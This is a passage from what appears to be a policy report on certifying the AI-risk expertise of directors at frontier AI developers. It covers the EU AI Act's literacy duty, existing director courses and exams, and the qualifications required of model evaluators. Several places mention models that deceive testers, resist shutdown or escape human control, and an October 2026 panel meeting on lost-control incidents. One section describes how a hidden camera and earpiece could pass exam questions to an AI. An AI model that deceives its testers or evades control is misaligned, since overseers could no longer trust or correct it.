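Opponents of early certification fear that it will entrench bad methods. A syllabus might teach directors to treat a model as safe if it fails a standard test of dangerous knowledge. If researchers then found a way to draw out abilities that the test had missed, course providers and certified directors would have a reason to defend the old teaching. Cem Kaner, a member of the ACM task force, thought this danger serious for software, and his *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* calls licensing premature and likely to do the profession serious harm.

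The evidence from Texas is weaker than that warning. Two Rice University professors had feared that licensing would push universities towards standardised courses. Four years after licensing began, they wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had practically no effect, good or bad, and that not one student had asked them about it. But a licence can do little to fix a field's methods in place if almost everyone ignores it. A directors' certificate that companies took seriously would be more useful, but it could also spread mistakes more widely.

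The worry about false assurance applies to boards too, but the ACM panel was very demanding when it asked for a test that assured public safety. A medical licence doesn't assure that patients survive, but most people would still prefer a licensed surgeon. A fairer standard is whether a board would choose better people with the certificate than without it, and whether the certificate states clearly what the holder has not shown.

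Supporters of early certification can argue that, without it, people choose experts partly through personal connections. When Texas licensed engineers without an exam, it relied on long experience and nine references, which favoured people who already knew licensed engineers. A company looking for an AI safety director today is likely to ask researchers its executives know. Their recommendations have some value, since colleagues see how a person works. But Kahneman and Klein accept that peers can identify experts only when there is also evidence that their shared opinion reflects real success. Fire captains can say that a fire would have spread less if a certain colleague had been there. Nobody can yet say anything comparable about AI safety directors, so a director's good reputation may partly reflect agreement with the recommenders' school of thought.

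An exam written by those same researchers could have the same bias and give it official approval. At least outsiders could read a published syllabus and object to a question, which they can't do with a private phone call between a chief executive and a professor. That is a good reason to start by certifying the parts of the work that have settled answers, but a much weaker reason to certify general judgment.

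Some people also hope that certification itself would help the field mature, and an opinion article in Communications of the ACM says licensing has a good record of doing this in other disciplines. The software exam offers little support for that hope, because the guide to the body of knowledge was under way more than a decade before the exam and did not depend on it. The idea persists, though. *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (Warden, 2026) proposes a voluntary accreditation for software engineers and suggests that the ACM could host it.

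### Short-lived certificates and questions about uncertainty

Directors' certificates would need frequent renewal anyway because AI changes so quickly, and this would also limit the damage from teaching that turns out to be wrong. ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations* reports that NCEES generally updates its exam specifications every five to seven years, whereas a directors' certificate might last twelve or eighteen months. But frequent renewal won't correct a mistake if the people who write the syllabus repeat it every year.

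A certificate could state the year of its syllabus, such as "2027 syllabus", so that a board reading it in 2029 would know how old the holder's tested knowledge was. The syllabus could mark each statement as settled, disputed or open, and name the evidence that would change its status. When researchers overturned a settled statement, the certifier would notify every holder within weeks and ask which of their committee's past decisions had relied on it.

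The certifier could also test how candidates reason when the answer is unknown. An examiner might tell them to assume that there is a 30% chance a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. If the starting chance were 5%, it would fall to about 2%. Experts who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on both answers, because the starting chance is given in the question.

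Real decisions do not come with a starting point, so the exam would also need harder questions. Klein regards the ability to recognise that a situation is new as a mark of real expertise. An examiner could therefore include a case that no standard evaluation covers, and give marks to candidates who notice this and explain whom they would consult. Another question could use Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member writes down the reasons. Candidates would do the same for a proposed release.

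Marking such answers takes judgment, which invites the same kind of legal challenges that led the engineering examiners to adopt multiple choice. Examiners may also prefer candidates who share their own fears. They could reduce that bias by having two markers from rival schools of thought grade each answer separately and counting only the points that both accept. But candidates would then get no credit for correct insights that only one school recognises, and in an unsettled field those may include some of the most important insights.

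## Is AI literacy enough for a director?

Instead of certifying its directors, a company could make sure they all have a general understanding of AI and access to good advisers. Article 4 of the EU AI Act already obliges companies to support their people's AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding to use AI systems in an informed way and know their risks. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, calls this the first binding duty of its kind to cover a whole economy. But the duty mainly concerns people who use AI systems, and a company can fulfil it without any director understanding catastrophic risk.

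### What Article 4 requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025. The article covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use AI systems in their work. Under the original wording, both had to try, "to their best extent", to see that their staff and "other persons" who operated or used AI systems for them had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Companies had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the systems, and whom the systems would affect.

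Since 27 July 2026, companies have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" in the same group of people. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows a new sentence under which companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

Another law firm's briefing, A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the result an "obligation of means". A company must make an effort but is not responsible for the outcome, much as a doctor must treat a patient carefully but need not cure them. The words "to their best extent" had already softened the old duty, so the change is smaller than it looks. Still, a regulator can no longer ask whether a company's staff know enough, only whether the company took suitable measures.

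The EU nearly dropped the duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with encouragement of literacy by the Commission and member states, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, also favoured a voluntary model. The European Parliament insisted in March 2026 on keeping a duty, reworded as "support", and negotiators reached a deal in May. Cuatrecasas considers the final text almost identical to Parliament's version, while A&O Shearman thinks it is less prescriptive.

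The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the softer duty in recital 8 on the grounds that strict duties did not suit every kind of company and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. The softer duty covers both a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails and a frontier AI developer. These reasons are fair for the bakery but hardly apply to the developer, which can easily afford to train a dozen directors.

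### Does the duty cover directors?

A chief executive who sits on the board is normally an employee and so counts as staff. Non-executive directors usually have no employment contract, so Article 4 covers them only if they are "other persons". The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A that Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* dates to May 2025, explains that these are people who are not employees but fall broadly under the organisation's remit, such as contractors, service providers or even clients. If a client can qualify, a non-executive director probably can too.

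However, to be covered, a person must also deal with the operation and use of AI systems. The European Commission describes the target group as anyone in the organisation "directly dealing with an AI system", and a director may approve a model's release without ever working with it. A non-executive who has an AI assistant summarise the board papers is more clearly covered, but the relevant literacy then concerns the assistant and its mistakes, not the model awaiting release.

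Interface proposes three levels of training, based on how people interact with AI rather than on their seniority. The lowest is general awareness for everyone within the organisation's remit. The middle is for people whose jobs require them to use AI systems, and the highest is for those who operate or oversee "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A recruiter overseeing such software would need a documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year, while a non-executive director of a frontier developer might need only a record of awareness training. These levels make sense for a framework about using AI safely at work, but they would be a poor guide to who needs to understand catastrophic risk.

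Article 4 also probably has no bearing on what directors need to know during development. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Yet a safety committee may have to decide, months before release, whether a model is too dangerous to keep training or whether its test environment is secure enough.

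### What the Commission expects

As a minimum, the European Commission wants companies to give their people a general understanding of what AI is, how it works and what dangers it brings. Each company should also consider whether it develops AI systems or only uses them, work out what people need to know about the risks of those systems, and adapt its training to what they already know.

Article 4 does not require companies to measure anyone's knowledge or obtain a certificate, and an internal record of training is enough. People with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as AI-literate without further training, although this depends on the system and their qualifications. An AI developer's former head of research could therefore join the board already satisfying Article 4, even with no knowledge of biological weapons or of how a committee questions managers.

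The Commission updated its answers on the day the amendment took effect. The new version, quoted in Clemens's (2026) guide for freelancers, *EU AI Act Article 4*, still requires no certificate. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took a similar position on certification before the amendment, but warned in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results. An attendance record could therefore help a company in court even if it is weak evidence of learning.

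National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. The European Commission says that penalties must be proportionate and are more likely after an incident that resulted from a lack of training. The Commission's own AI Office may enforce Article 4 against frontier developers, because the amended Act gives it exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's chatbot. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 answers, which said that national authorities, not the AI Office, were responsible for enforcing Article 4.

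The Act's definition of AI literacy is broad enough to include catastrophic risk. It covers awareness of the "possible harm" AI can cause, which for a frontier developer could mean a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon. But in the Commission's own example, a company's employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, and should know about hallucination, the tendency of AI models to state false things as fact. The Commission also suggests extra measures for "high-risk" systems, but in the Act that label mostly covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

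Article 4 does not mention "systemic risk", the large-scale harm that the EU covers in separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules give the Commission much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Code of Practice requires that people responsible for systemic risk have resources that include access to knowledge (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). This is closer to what a safety committee needs than anything in Article 4, but a director who has access to knowledge may still be unable to use it.

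### What a developer would owe its board

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with an unexpectedly high score on a biology evaluation. On a narrow reading of Article 4, the developer has no duty to make its non-executive directors AI literate unless they use AI in their board work. If they do, a page of advice on checking summaries and protecting confidential papers would probably meet that duty.

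On a generous reading, an AI literacy requirement covers every director, and the developer must consider the worst harm its systems could do and what each director already knows. It might explain how evaluations work to a retired bank chairman and give a former head of research a briefing on biological weapons. It might also repeat the sessions before every major release and record who attended. This programme would be worthwhile, and a board that completed it would probably ask better questions.

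Even then, the developer would comply if a director attended every session and understood none of them. The duty falls on the developer, so a regulator could not use Article 4 to block a director's appointment or remove an ignorant director. Directors who did understand the sessions would know that a model might help someone make a weapon and that testers check whether it will. They might still accept forty failed attempts to get that help as proof that the model was safe.

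A developer that wanted to test its directors' literacy anyway would find few suitable tests. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were for students and the general public, and that researchers had checked few of them beyond basic validity. Interface therefore recommends against certifying AI literacy until a validated way to measure it exists. It fears that certification now would become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses.

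### The case for generalist directors

Many company lawyers would say that directors need only AI literacy, because they can get specialist knowledge from others. Gesser, Juergens and Regner, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, present much of this argument in *Board Oversight of AI*, an April 2026 article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. They think all directors should have basic AI literacy but see several problems with appointing a dedicated AI expert.

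Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualities a public company needs in a director. Many of those who do have worked in the technology industry, and they may own shares in AI companies or have ties to suppliers. Board seats are limited, so an AI specialist may take the place of someone who understands another serious risk, such as cybersecurity or politics. The board can also get AI expertise from managers and outside advisers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on them in good faith.

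Even a board with an AI researcher on it would need advisers on other subjects. As the risks change, a board can also replace its advisers much more easily than its directors.

Gesser and colleagues also worry that the other directors will defer too much to a designated expert. Those directors may challenge managers less and stop learning about AI themselves, so that one person's judgment replaces the board's.

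How much damage this does depends on how good the expert is. Suppose that each of five committee members would judge a release correctly 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote would then be right about 68% of the time. If four of them simply followed a fifth who was right 65% of the time, the committee would do slightly worse. But if the fifth was right 80% of the time, following that person would be better than having all five vote on their own judgment, which would give the right answer about 75% of the time. Assuming independent errors also overstates the accuracy of a vote if the generalists have all read the same summary from the same managers, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

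Gesser and colleagues say that these difficulties should not dissuade a company from appointing an expert director if it finds a suitable candidate. They also say that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert on the board at only a very small percentage of companies. Frontier AI developers must be among them, since the models are both their main product and the source of the danger. These companies do face a shortage of candidates, but the shortage doesn't make the work any easier for a director who lacks the knowledge.

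### When the advisers disagree

Relying on advisers works well when they agree, or when a layperson can tell which is more likely to be right. A director of a supermarket chain who hears conflicting advice about a tax bill can look at each adviser's record, ask a third firm and expect most tax lawyers to reach a similar answer. A director of a frontier AI developer has much less evidence for choosing between advisers, because AI safety researchers disagree about basic methods and none of them has a record of correctly predicting catastrophes.

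Suppose the head of evaluations says a new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and the external auditor replies that the testers gave up too early. The committee could hire a third expert, but that person may belong to one school of thought or the other, and someone has to choose which. Always siding with the more cautious adviser would not be safe either, since the company might never release anything, and advisers who noticed the habit could get their way by sounding alarmed.

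The company also has a stake in the answer. The head of evaluations may own shares that would gain value from a successful launch, and the auditor may want to be rehired next year. A safety team, by contrast, may get a larger budget if it finds more danger. Even honest advisers tend to look less hard for flaws, such as a test that nobody ran, when a conclusion suits them.

Delaware's protection for directors who rely on advisers only partly solves this problem. The head of evaluations and the auditor could both meet the law's conditions while giving opposite advice. The directors might then be safe from liability even if they followed the adviser who was wrong about the model.

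Good procedures can reduce how much directors need to know. Judges and juries often decide between opposing experts, helped by lawyers with an incentive to expose weaknesses in the other side's evidence. A safety committee could copy this by hiring an adviser who answers only to the committee and by asking someone to argue against each release. It could also ask the head of evaluations, and then the auditor, which result would have changed the conclusion.

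The members would still have to judge the replies. The head of evaluations might say that the team would have stopped the release if the model had given a complete recipe. An AI-literate generalist might find that reassuring, but a competent director would notice that a model could be very dangerous without giving a complete recipe. It could, for example, correct the mistakes that make novices fail. The director would ask whether anyone had tested for that.

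## What do existing AI certificates and director courses test?

Directors who want to know more about AI than the law requires can choose from many courses, and people who manage or audit AI systems can sit several exams. Most of these programmes prepare people to oversee companies that use AI. Their published syllabuses rarely mention the dangers that a safety committee at a frontier developer has to judge.

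### Courses for directors

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, sells the *Effective AI Oversight for Directors Certificate Program*, which it developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Directors have up to six months to complete ten online modules and two attempts at a final exam. After an introduction, three modules cover data and strategy, and three explain what AI is, what infrastructure it needs and what a company's head of data and AI does. One module then covers responsible governance, another covers security and reliability, and the last brings the lessons together. Although the modules take only 22 hours in total, NACD says that passing the exam shows "competency mastery" of AI oversight.

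NACD's *AI Strategy and Governance* is a two-hour workshop for a whole board. NACD awards the certificate to the organisation, which can cite it in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote on directors. The workshop has seven learning objectives, including legal duties, ethics and competitive strategy, so each gets about 17 minutes on average. NACD presents the workshop as an addition to directors' own study. Its page gives no expiry date for the certificate, so a company might continue to cite it after most of the directors who attended have left.

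INSEAD, a business school near Paris, runs a four-day AI for Boards course, and applicants must have spent at least a year on a board. According to INSEAD's *Steering board governance in an AI-driven world*, participants discuss cases and do role-play and simulations. These exercises could show how a director questions a reluctant manager, but INSEAD doesn't mention any grading. Participants receive a certificate when they complete the course.

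The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) offers a course with the University of Sydney that takes a total of 50 hours over two and a half weeks, according to the university's *AI Fluency for Directors Sprint*. Participants can earn a digital badge by completing an optional project (AICD, *Stay ahead in today's tech-driven world*) about their own organisation (University of Sydney, *Sydney Executive Plus*). The badge is better evidence of competence than attendance, because the holder has at least had to apply the lessons to a real case.

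### Exams for professionals

IAPP, an association that began with privacy specialists, certifies people as Artificial Intelligence Governance Professionals (AIGP). IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions and recommends at least 30 hours of study. Only 85 questions count towards the score, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. One sample question is about what makes an AI system explainable, and the right answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning. The real exam also includes case studies, so it may be harder than the samples. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* gives the certification a two-year term, after which holders renew it with 20 credits of further education.

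ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, offers AI certifications to people who already hold a related certification. According to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is open only to holders of CISM or CISSP, two established security certifications. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for IT auditors and some accountants. In April 2026, ISACA opened a third exam, Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), mainly for risk managers.

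In the AAISM exam, 38% of the questions cover technologies and controls, and governance and risk management account for 31% each. AI operations, such as testing AI systems and handling incidents, make up the largest part of the AAIA exam, at 46%. ISACA's 2025 guide for AAIA candidates describes 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. Training Camp, which sells exam courses, lists the same length and fees for AAISM in *The Advanced in AI Security Management Certification Explained*. Holders of either certification must complete ten hours of AI education a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAISM certified* and *How to get AAIA certified*.

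In this table, a dash means that the provider's page lists nothing under that heading.

| Programme | Entry requirement | Time | Test | Renewal | Price | Stated topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD certificate | — | 22 hours | Final exam, two attempts | — | $3,995 to $4,995 | Data, strategy, infrastructure, governance, security |
| NACD workshop | Whole board | 2 hours | — | — | — | Oversight roles, strategy, ethics, disclosure, legal duties |
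| INSEAD AI for Boards | One year on a board | 4 days | — | — | 11,600, probably euros | Strategy, data-driven decisions, ethical and regulatory risk |
| AICD and Sydney course | — | 50 hours | Optional project | — | A$1,395 | How AI works, data, opportunities, risks, strategy |
| IAPP AIGP | — | 2.75-hour exam | 100 multiple-choice questions | 20 credits every two years | $649 or $799 | Laws, standards, AI development and use |
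| ISACA AAISM | CISM or CISSP | 2.5-hour exam | 90 questions | 10 hours of AI education a year | $459 or $599, plus $50 to apply | Governance, risk management, security controls |
| ISACA AAIA | An audit or accounting credential | 2.5-hour exam | 90 multiple-choice questions | 10 hours of AI education a year | $459 or $599, plus $50 to apply | Governance, AI operations, audit techniques |

### Which dangers the syllabuses name

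Six subjects are central to a frontier developer's safety committee: tests for dangerous capabilities, models that deceive people or pursue goals their developers did not intend, loss of human control, misuse for biological or cyber attacks, the security of model weights, and decisions to pause or withhold a model.

The next table compares the published syllabuses with this list. "Named" means that a heading, task or description mentions the subject or a specific example of it. "Related" means that the syllabus mentions a closely related subject instead. In column order, these related subjects are testing or limiting what AI systems can do, harmful actions by AI, human oversight, threats and attacks involving AI, the security of AI systems, and choices about whether to train, deploy or retire a system. A dash means that the syllabus mentions neither the subject nor the related one, but the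 course may still teach the subject, since most of these syllabuses are lists of headings.

INSEAD's course, the Australian course and NACD's workshop are missing from the table because their public descriptions are too short to code fairly. For comparison, the last row covers AGI Strategy, a free course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people who want to work on AI safety.

| Syllabus | Dangerous-capability tests | Deceptive or misaligned models | Loss of control | Biological or cyber misuse | Security of weights | Pausing or withholding |
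|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD certificate | — | — | — | — | Related | — |
| IAPP AIGP | Related | — | — | — | — | Related |
| ISACA AAISM | Related | — | Related | Related | Related | — |
| ISACA AAIA | Related | — | Related | Related | Related | Related |
| ISACA AAIR | Related | — | Related | Related | Related | Related |
| BlueDot AGI Strategy | Related | Related | Named | Named | — | Related |

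None of the first five syllabuses names any of the six subjects. IAPP's comes closest on the last subject, with a heading on the risks "relevant to the decision to deploy the AI system". The full AIGP syllabus has more detail under each heading, so its dashes are weak evidence that a subject is missing. A "Related" is also weak evidence that a subject is covered, because a class on testing could be about whether a model helps people make pathogens or about whether it treats loan applicants fairly.

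Some of the wording is easy to misread. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* includes the task of checking that AI systems "are aligned to business objectives". Here, "aligned" means that a system suits the company's plans, which a model could do perfectly while deceiving its testers. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* includes identifying "the AI threat landscape". For most security managers, that means attacks on their own company's systems, but a frontier developer's directors must also consider how strangers could use the company's model to harm other people.

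ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* is the most relevant of the three to a board's work. The tasks it lists include testing human oversight at critical decision points and reporting AI risk to the board. A director who understood both would ask better questions. But the document's headings treat AI risk as an addition to a company's existing list of risks, which is the wrong starting point when the product itself could cause a catastrophe.

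### Why the programmes look like this

Most directors oversee companies that use AI. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a model to predict how much bread each shop will sell. Its directors should know whether the data is good, whether the company is using customers' information lawfully, and what happens if the supplier fails. Because the supplier keeps the model's weights and decides when to release a new version, a class on managing suppliers is far more useful to this board than one on stolen weights.

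ISACA says it created AAISM so that security professionals could show they can use "enterprise AI solutions" while managing the risks. INSEAD says its course is about effective oversight of a company's AI strategy.

A course for directors of frontier developers would also earn little, because there are few such directors to train. Even if thirty of them paid NACD's highest price of $4,995, the course would bring in just under $150,000. That might not cover the cost of writing it with specialists in pathogens, network security and model evaluation, and the course would need frequent rewriting. ISACA says its exams focus on core knowledge that will stay relevant for the foreseeable future. That suits an exam with a large market, but it would exclude many of the newest problems that a frontier developer's directors face.

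### Courses that teach catastrophic risk

The courses that do cover these dangers certify very little. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has units on how quickly AI might improve, how it could cause great harm and what defences are possible. One unit covers "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. Other units cover catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant's account, puts the course at about 25 hours.

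BlueDot Impact gives a digital course completion certificate to everyone who finishes the course. It has an attendance policy, so a certificate should at least mean that the holder attended. But the unit list presents the main threats as options, so one graduate may have spent 45 minutes on pandemics while another chose the concentration of power, and their certificates would look the same. The course is also designed to help people choose a career, which is a different aim from preparing them to question a developer's managers.

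The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, also runs a free online course based on its textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The book covers malicious use, AI systems that escape human control, and safety engineering, including how to think about rare and extreme events. A new director at a frontier developer would probably learn more about the subject matter of the job from either free course than from NACD's, but completing either one would not show that the director could find the weakest assumption in a risk report.

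### What completion proves

A certificate from INSEAD shows that an experienced director spent four days on the subject. A certificate from NACD shows that someone passed an exam within two attempts. NACD's page gives no pass mark, sample questions or pass rate, so a company can't tell how hard the exam was.

The ISACA and IAPP exams are better evidence of knowledge, because the organisers check candidates' identity and supervise them. Even so, candidates can pass with large gaps in their knowledge. ISACA scores the AAIA exam on the total number of correct answers, whatever the subject. A candidate who got every question on auditing techniques wrong could still answer up to 79% of the exam correctly, which might well be enough to pass. ISACA reports results on a scale from 200 to 800 with a pass mark of 450, but its guide does not give the number of correct answers needed to reach that mark.

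Candidates may take the AAIA exam up to four times in twelve months. Someone with a 40% chance of passing each time, who learned nothing between attempts, would have about an 87% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.6⁴). An employer who sees the credential can't tell this person from someone who passed easily the first time.

IAPP's *Understanding And Assessing Professional Credentials And Training* advises readers to ask whether an exam tests experience and competence or "merely retention of knowledge", and whether a third party has accredited the credential. IAPP's *Candidate Handbook* says that its own AIGP does not yet have accreditation from ANAB, the American board that accredits certifiers under ISO/IEC 17024. Four of IAPP's privacy credentials do have ANAB accreditation, according to its *ANAB Accreditation*. ISACA's 2025 guide likewise lists accreditation only for four older certifications.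 The AI credentials are new, so their lack of accreditation may reflect their age more than their quality.

Pass rates are hard to find. *AIGP Pass Rate*, a page on an exam-preparation site, says that IAPP has never published any and estimates that about half of first-time candidates fail the AIGP. The site has a reason to make the exam sound difficult. Even a reliable figure would reveal little about the exam's difficulty, because a 90% pass rate could mean that the exam was easy or that the candidates were well prepared.

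Evidence about what graduates do afterwards would be more useful, but the providers offer almost none. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. This figure measures careers and has no comparison with similar people who didn't take the course, so many of the graduates might have found the same jobs anyway. None of the providers' course pages cites a study of whether graduates make better decisions about AI risk.

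### Exams that an AI model could sit

Candidates can take the AIGP and ISACA exams at home, and a current AI model could almost certainly pass them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 model had passed a simulated American bar exam, and models have improved greatly since. Certifiers therefore have to worry that candidates could get a model's help without the supervisor noticing.

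ISACA requires candidates who take its exams at home to install a secure browser, show the supervisor the room on camera, and hold a mirror or phone up to the webcam to reveal the screen, the keyboard and the edges of the monitor. They may not use notes, headphones, smart glasses or other programs, or move their lips while reading. But the supervisor sees only what the webcam shows, so a hidden camera could send each question to an AI model and a tiny earpiece could return the answer.

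A little cheating can make an exam pass much less reliable. Suppose that 100 people take an exam and 60 of them are competent. If nobody cheats, 54 of the competent candidates and 6 of the others pass, so one pass in ten is a mistake. If ten of the incompetent candidates who would have failed used an AI model and passed, 16 of the 70 passes would be mistakes, or nearly one in four.

Cheating is much harder at a test centre, where staff can lock away phones and watch the whole room. ISACA already requires AAISM candidates in India, mainland China and Hong Kong to take the exam at one. IAPP's *AIGP Certification Exam* describes a paper sitting, supervised by IAPP staff, at a conference in October 2026. A certifier with only about thirty directors to examine could easily bring them all into one room.

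Coursework is easier to fake. A director could give an AI assistant the company's annual report and ask it to write most of a project like the one in the Australian course. The result might be good, and an examiner who read only the finished text could not reliably tell whether the director had done the thinking.

A certifier could give every candidate the same AI assistant and measure what the candidate adds, instead of banning assistants. It would first have the assistant take the exam alone. If the assistant scored 85%, a candidate who also scored 85% might only have copied its answers. The certifier could keep only the questions that the assistant got wrong, but some of those would be badly written, and the next model might answer the rest correctly.

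A better exam would test whether candidates can check an AI assistant's work. An examiner could give them a long risk report and an AI-written summary that omits one important fact, for example that the testers had only two days with the model. Candidates would pass if they found the omission and explained why it mattered to the release.

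## How do existing rules define expertise in severe AI risk?

No law or code defines what a company director must know about severe AI risk. But regulators and researchers have defined who is fit to test dangerous models, advise governments about them and audit the companies that build them. These definitions are the best available starting point for a directors' standard, although they rely mostly on a person's past work and none yet includes a test of judgment.

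### Teams that test models

The EU's Code of Practice does set requirements for the people who evaluate models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. Appendix 3.4 gives three "indicative" qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
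- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for that risk, which other researchers have peer-reviewed or widely use
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

Any one of these is enough to indicate expertise, and a company may accept other evidence because the list is only indicative.

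An expert's qualifications must fit the risk being tested. Companies that sign the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A virologist with a PhD who had never tested an AI model would count as an expert for a test of biological risk, as long as a colleague supplied the technical skill. The PhD would not count as a qualification for testing whether a model resists being shut down.

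The allowance for nascent fields matters most for loss of control, which few people have studied for long. An engineer who spent ten years looking for faults in aircraft autopilots could argue that this knowledge transfers directly. The developer decides whether to accept that argument, although the EU's AI Office can review how well the developer follows the Code.

Qualified evaluators can still do poor work if they lack time or access, so Appendix 3.4 also covers resources. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since testing the finished product may show only that its safeguards worked during the test.

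These requirements apply to the full risk assessment that a company must complete, at a minimum, before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose, and those tests need not follow Appendix 3. A safety committee deciding halfway through training whether to continue may therefore be reading results from people with none of the listed qualifications.

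### When a company finds no qualified evaluator

Appendix 3.5 requires companies to use "adequately qualified" outside evaluators as well. Two of its three conditions concern secrecy. Evaluators need suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The other condition is that they have "significant domain expertise" in the risk and are skilled and experienced in evaluating models. This is nearly circular, because it defines a qualified evaluator as someone with a lot of expertise. It doesn't mention a PhD or a number of years of experience.

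A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also do so if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues don't specify how much difference that uncertainty should make. If a developer's own team finds no sign that a model helps novices make a pathogen, and no outsider checks the result, the developer might add a safeguard or postpone the release. It might instead acknowledge the uncertainty in a sentence and release the model on schedule.

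A low standard for evaluators results in weak ones, but the exception also gives developers an incentive to set a very high standard, because they may then find nobody who meets it and escape outside testing altogether. The requirement to search early and notify any evaluators they identify makes it harder to avoid testing this way on purpose. A director could also ask who responded to the call and why the company turned them down.

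### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also created a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications from people who could show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, tend to do and affect
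- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards, and the company policies that go with them
- misuse and other risks from deployment, such as weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- cyber attacks that use AI
- developers' own security, including theft of model weights
- risks that emerge from models themselves, such as deception and self-replication
- measuring the computing power used in training.

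This is probably the most complete official list of what there is to know about severe AI risk. It covers five of the six subjects missing from the directors' courses and professional exams. The sixth, decisions to pause or withhold a model, appears only indirectly, under "deployment strategies" and "scaling policies".

Applicants to the panel needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. This rule is narrower than the Code's. An engineer who had protected a developer's model weights for ten years without publishing anything could join an evaluation team under the Code but would have struggled to join the panel.

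To qualify as independent, applicants could not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they applied or at any time during their term. They also had to declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research funding from the previous five years.

Applicants had to send the European Commission a CV, a letter of up to two pages and a declaration of interests, and could add supporting documents. One criterion was the ability to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", which comes close to judgment. However, the call mentions no interview or exercise to test for it.

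On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced the panel's 60 members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most work in universities, and no country has more than three. That limit helps a public body earn trust across Europe, but it means a strong applicant could lose a seat to a weaker one from another country. People who met the criteria but did not get a seat went onto a reserve list, so a place on the panel doesn't prove that someone is among the 60 best candidates.

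The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model if a simple majority of members agrees. According to the European Commission's page about the panel, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models. The panel must publish its opinions unless they would reveal secrets. In a few years, those opinions may provide a record of what a group of experts concluded before anyone knew how events would turn out, which no CV can provide.

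### A proposed credential for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credential for people who audit frontier developers. The credential's first tier would establish basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add specialty endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security and biosecurity. A firm could earn accreditation if it had enough credentialed staff and a good quality management system.

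The paper uses "accreditation" for both people and firms, but for a person this would be a certification. People without certification could still do technical analysis in a limited role. No auditor would have to know everything, since a lead auditor could hire specialists while remaining responsible for the whole audit.

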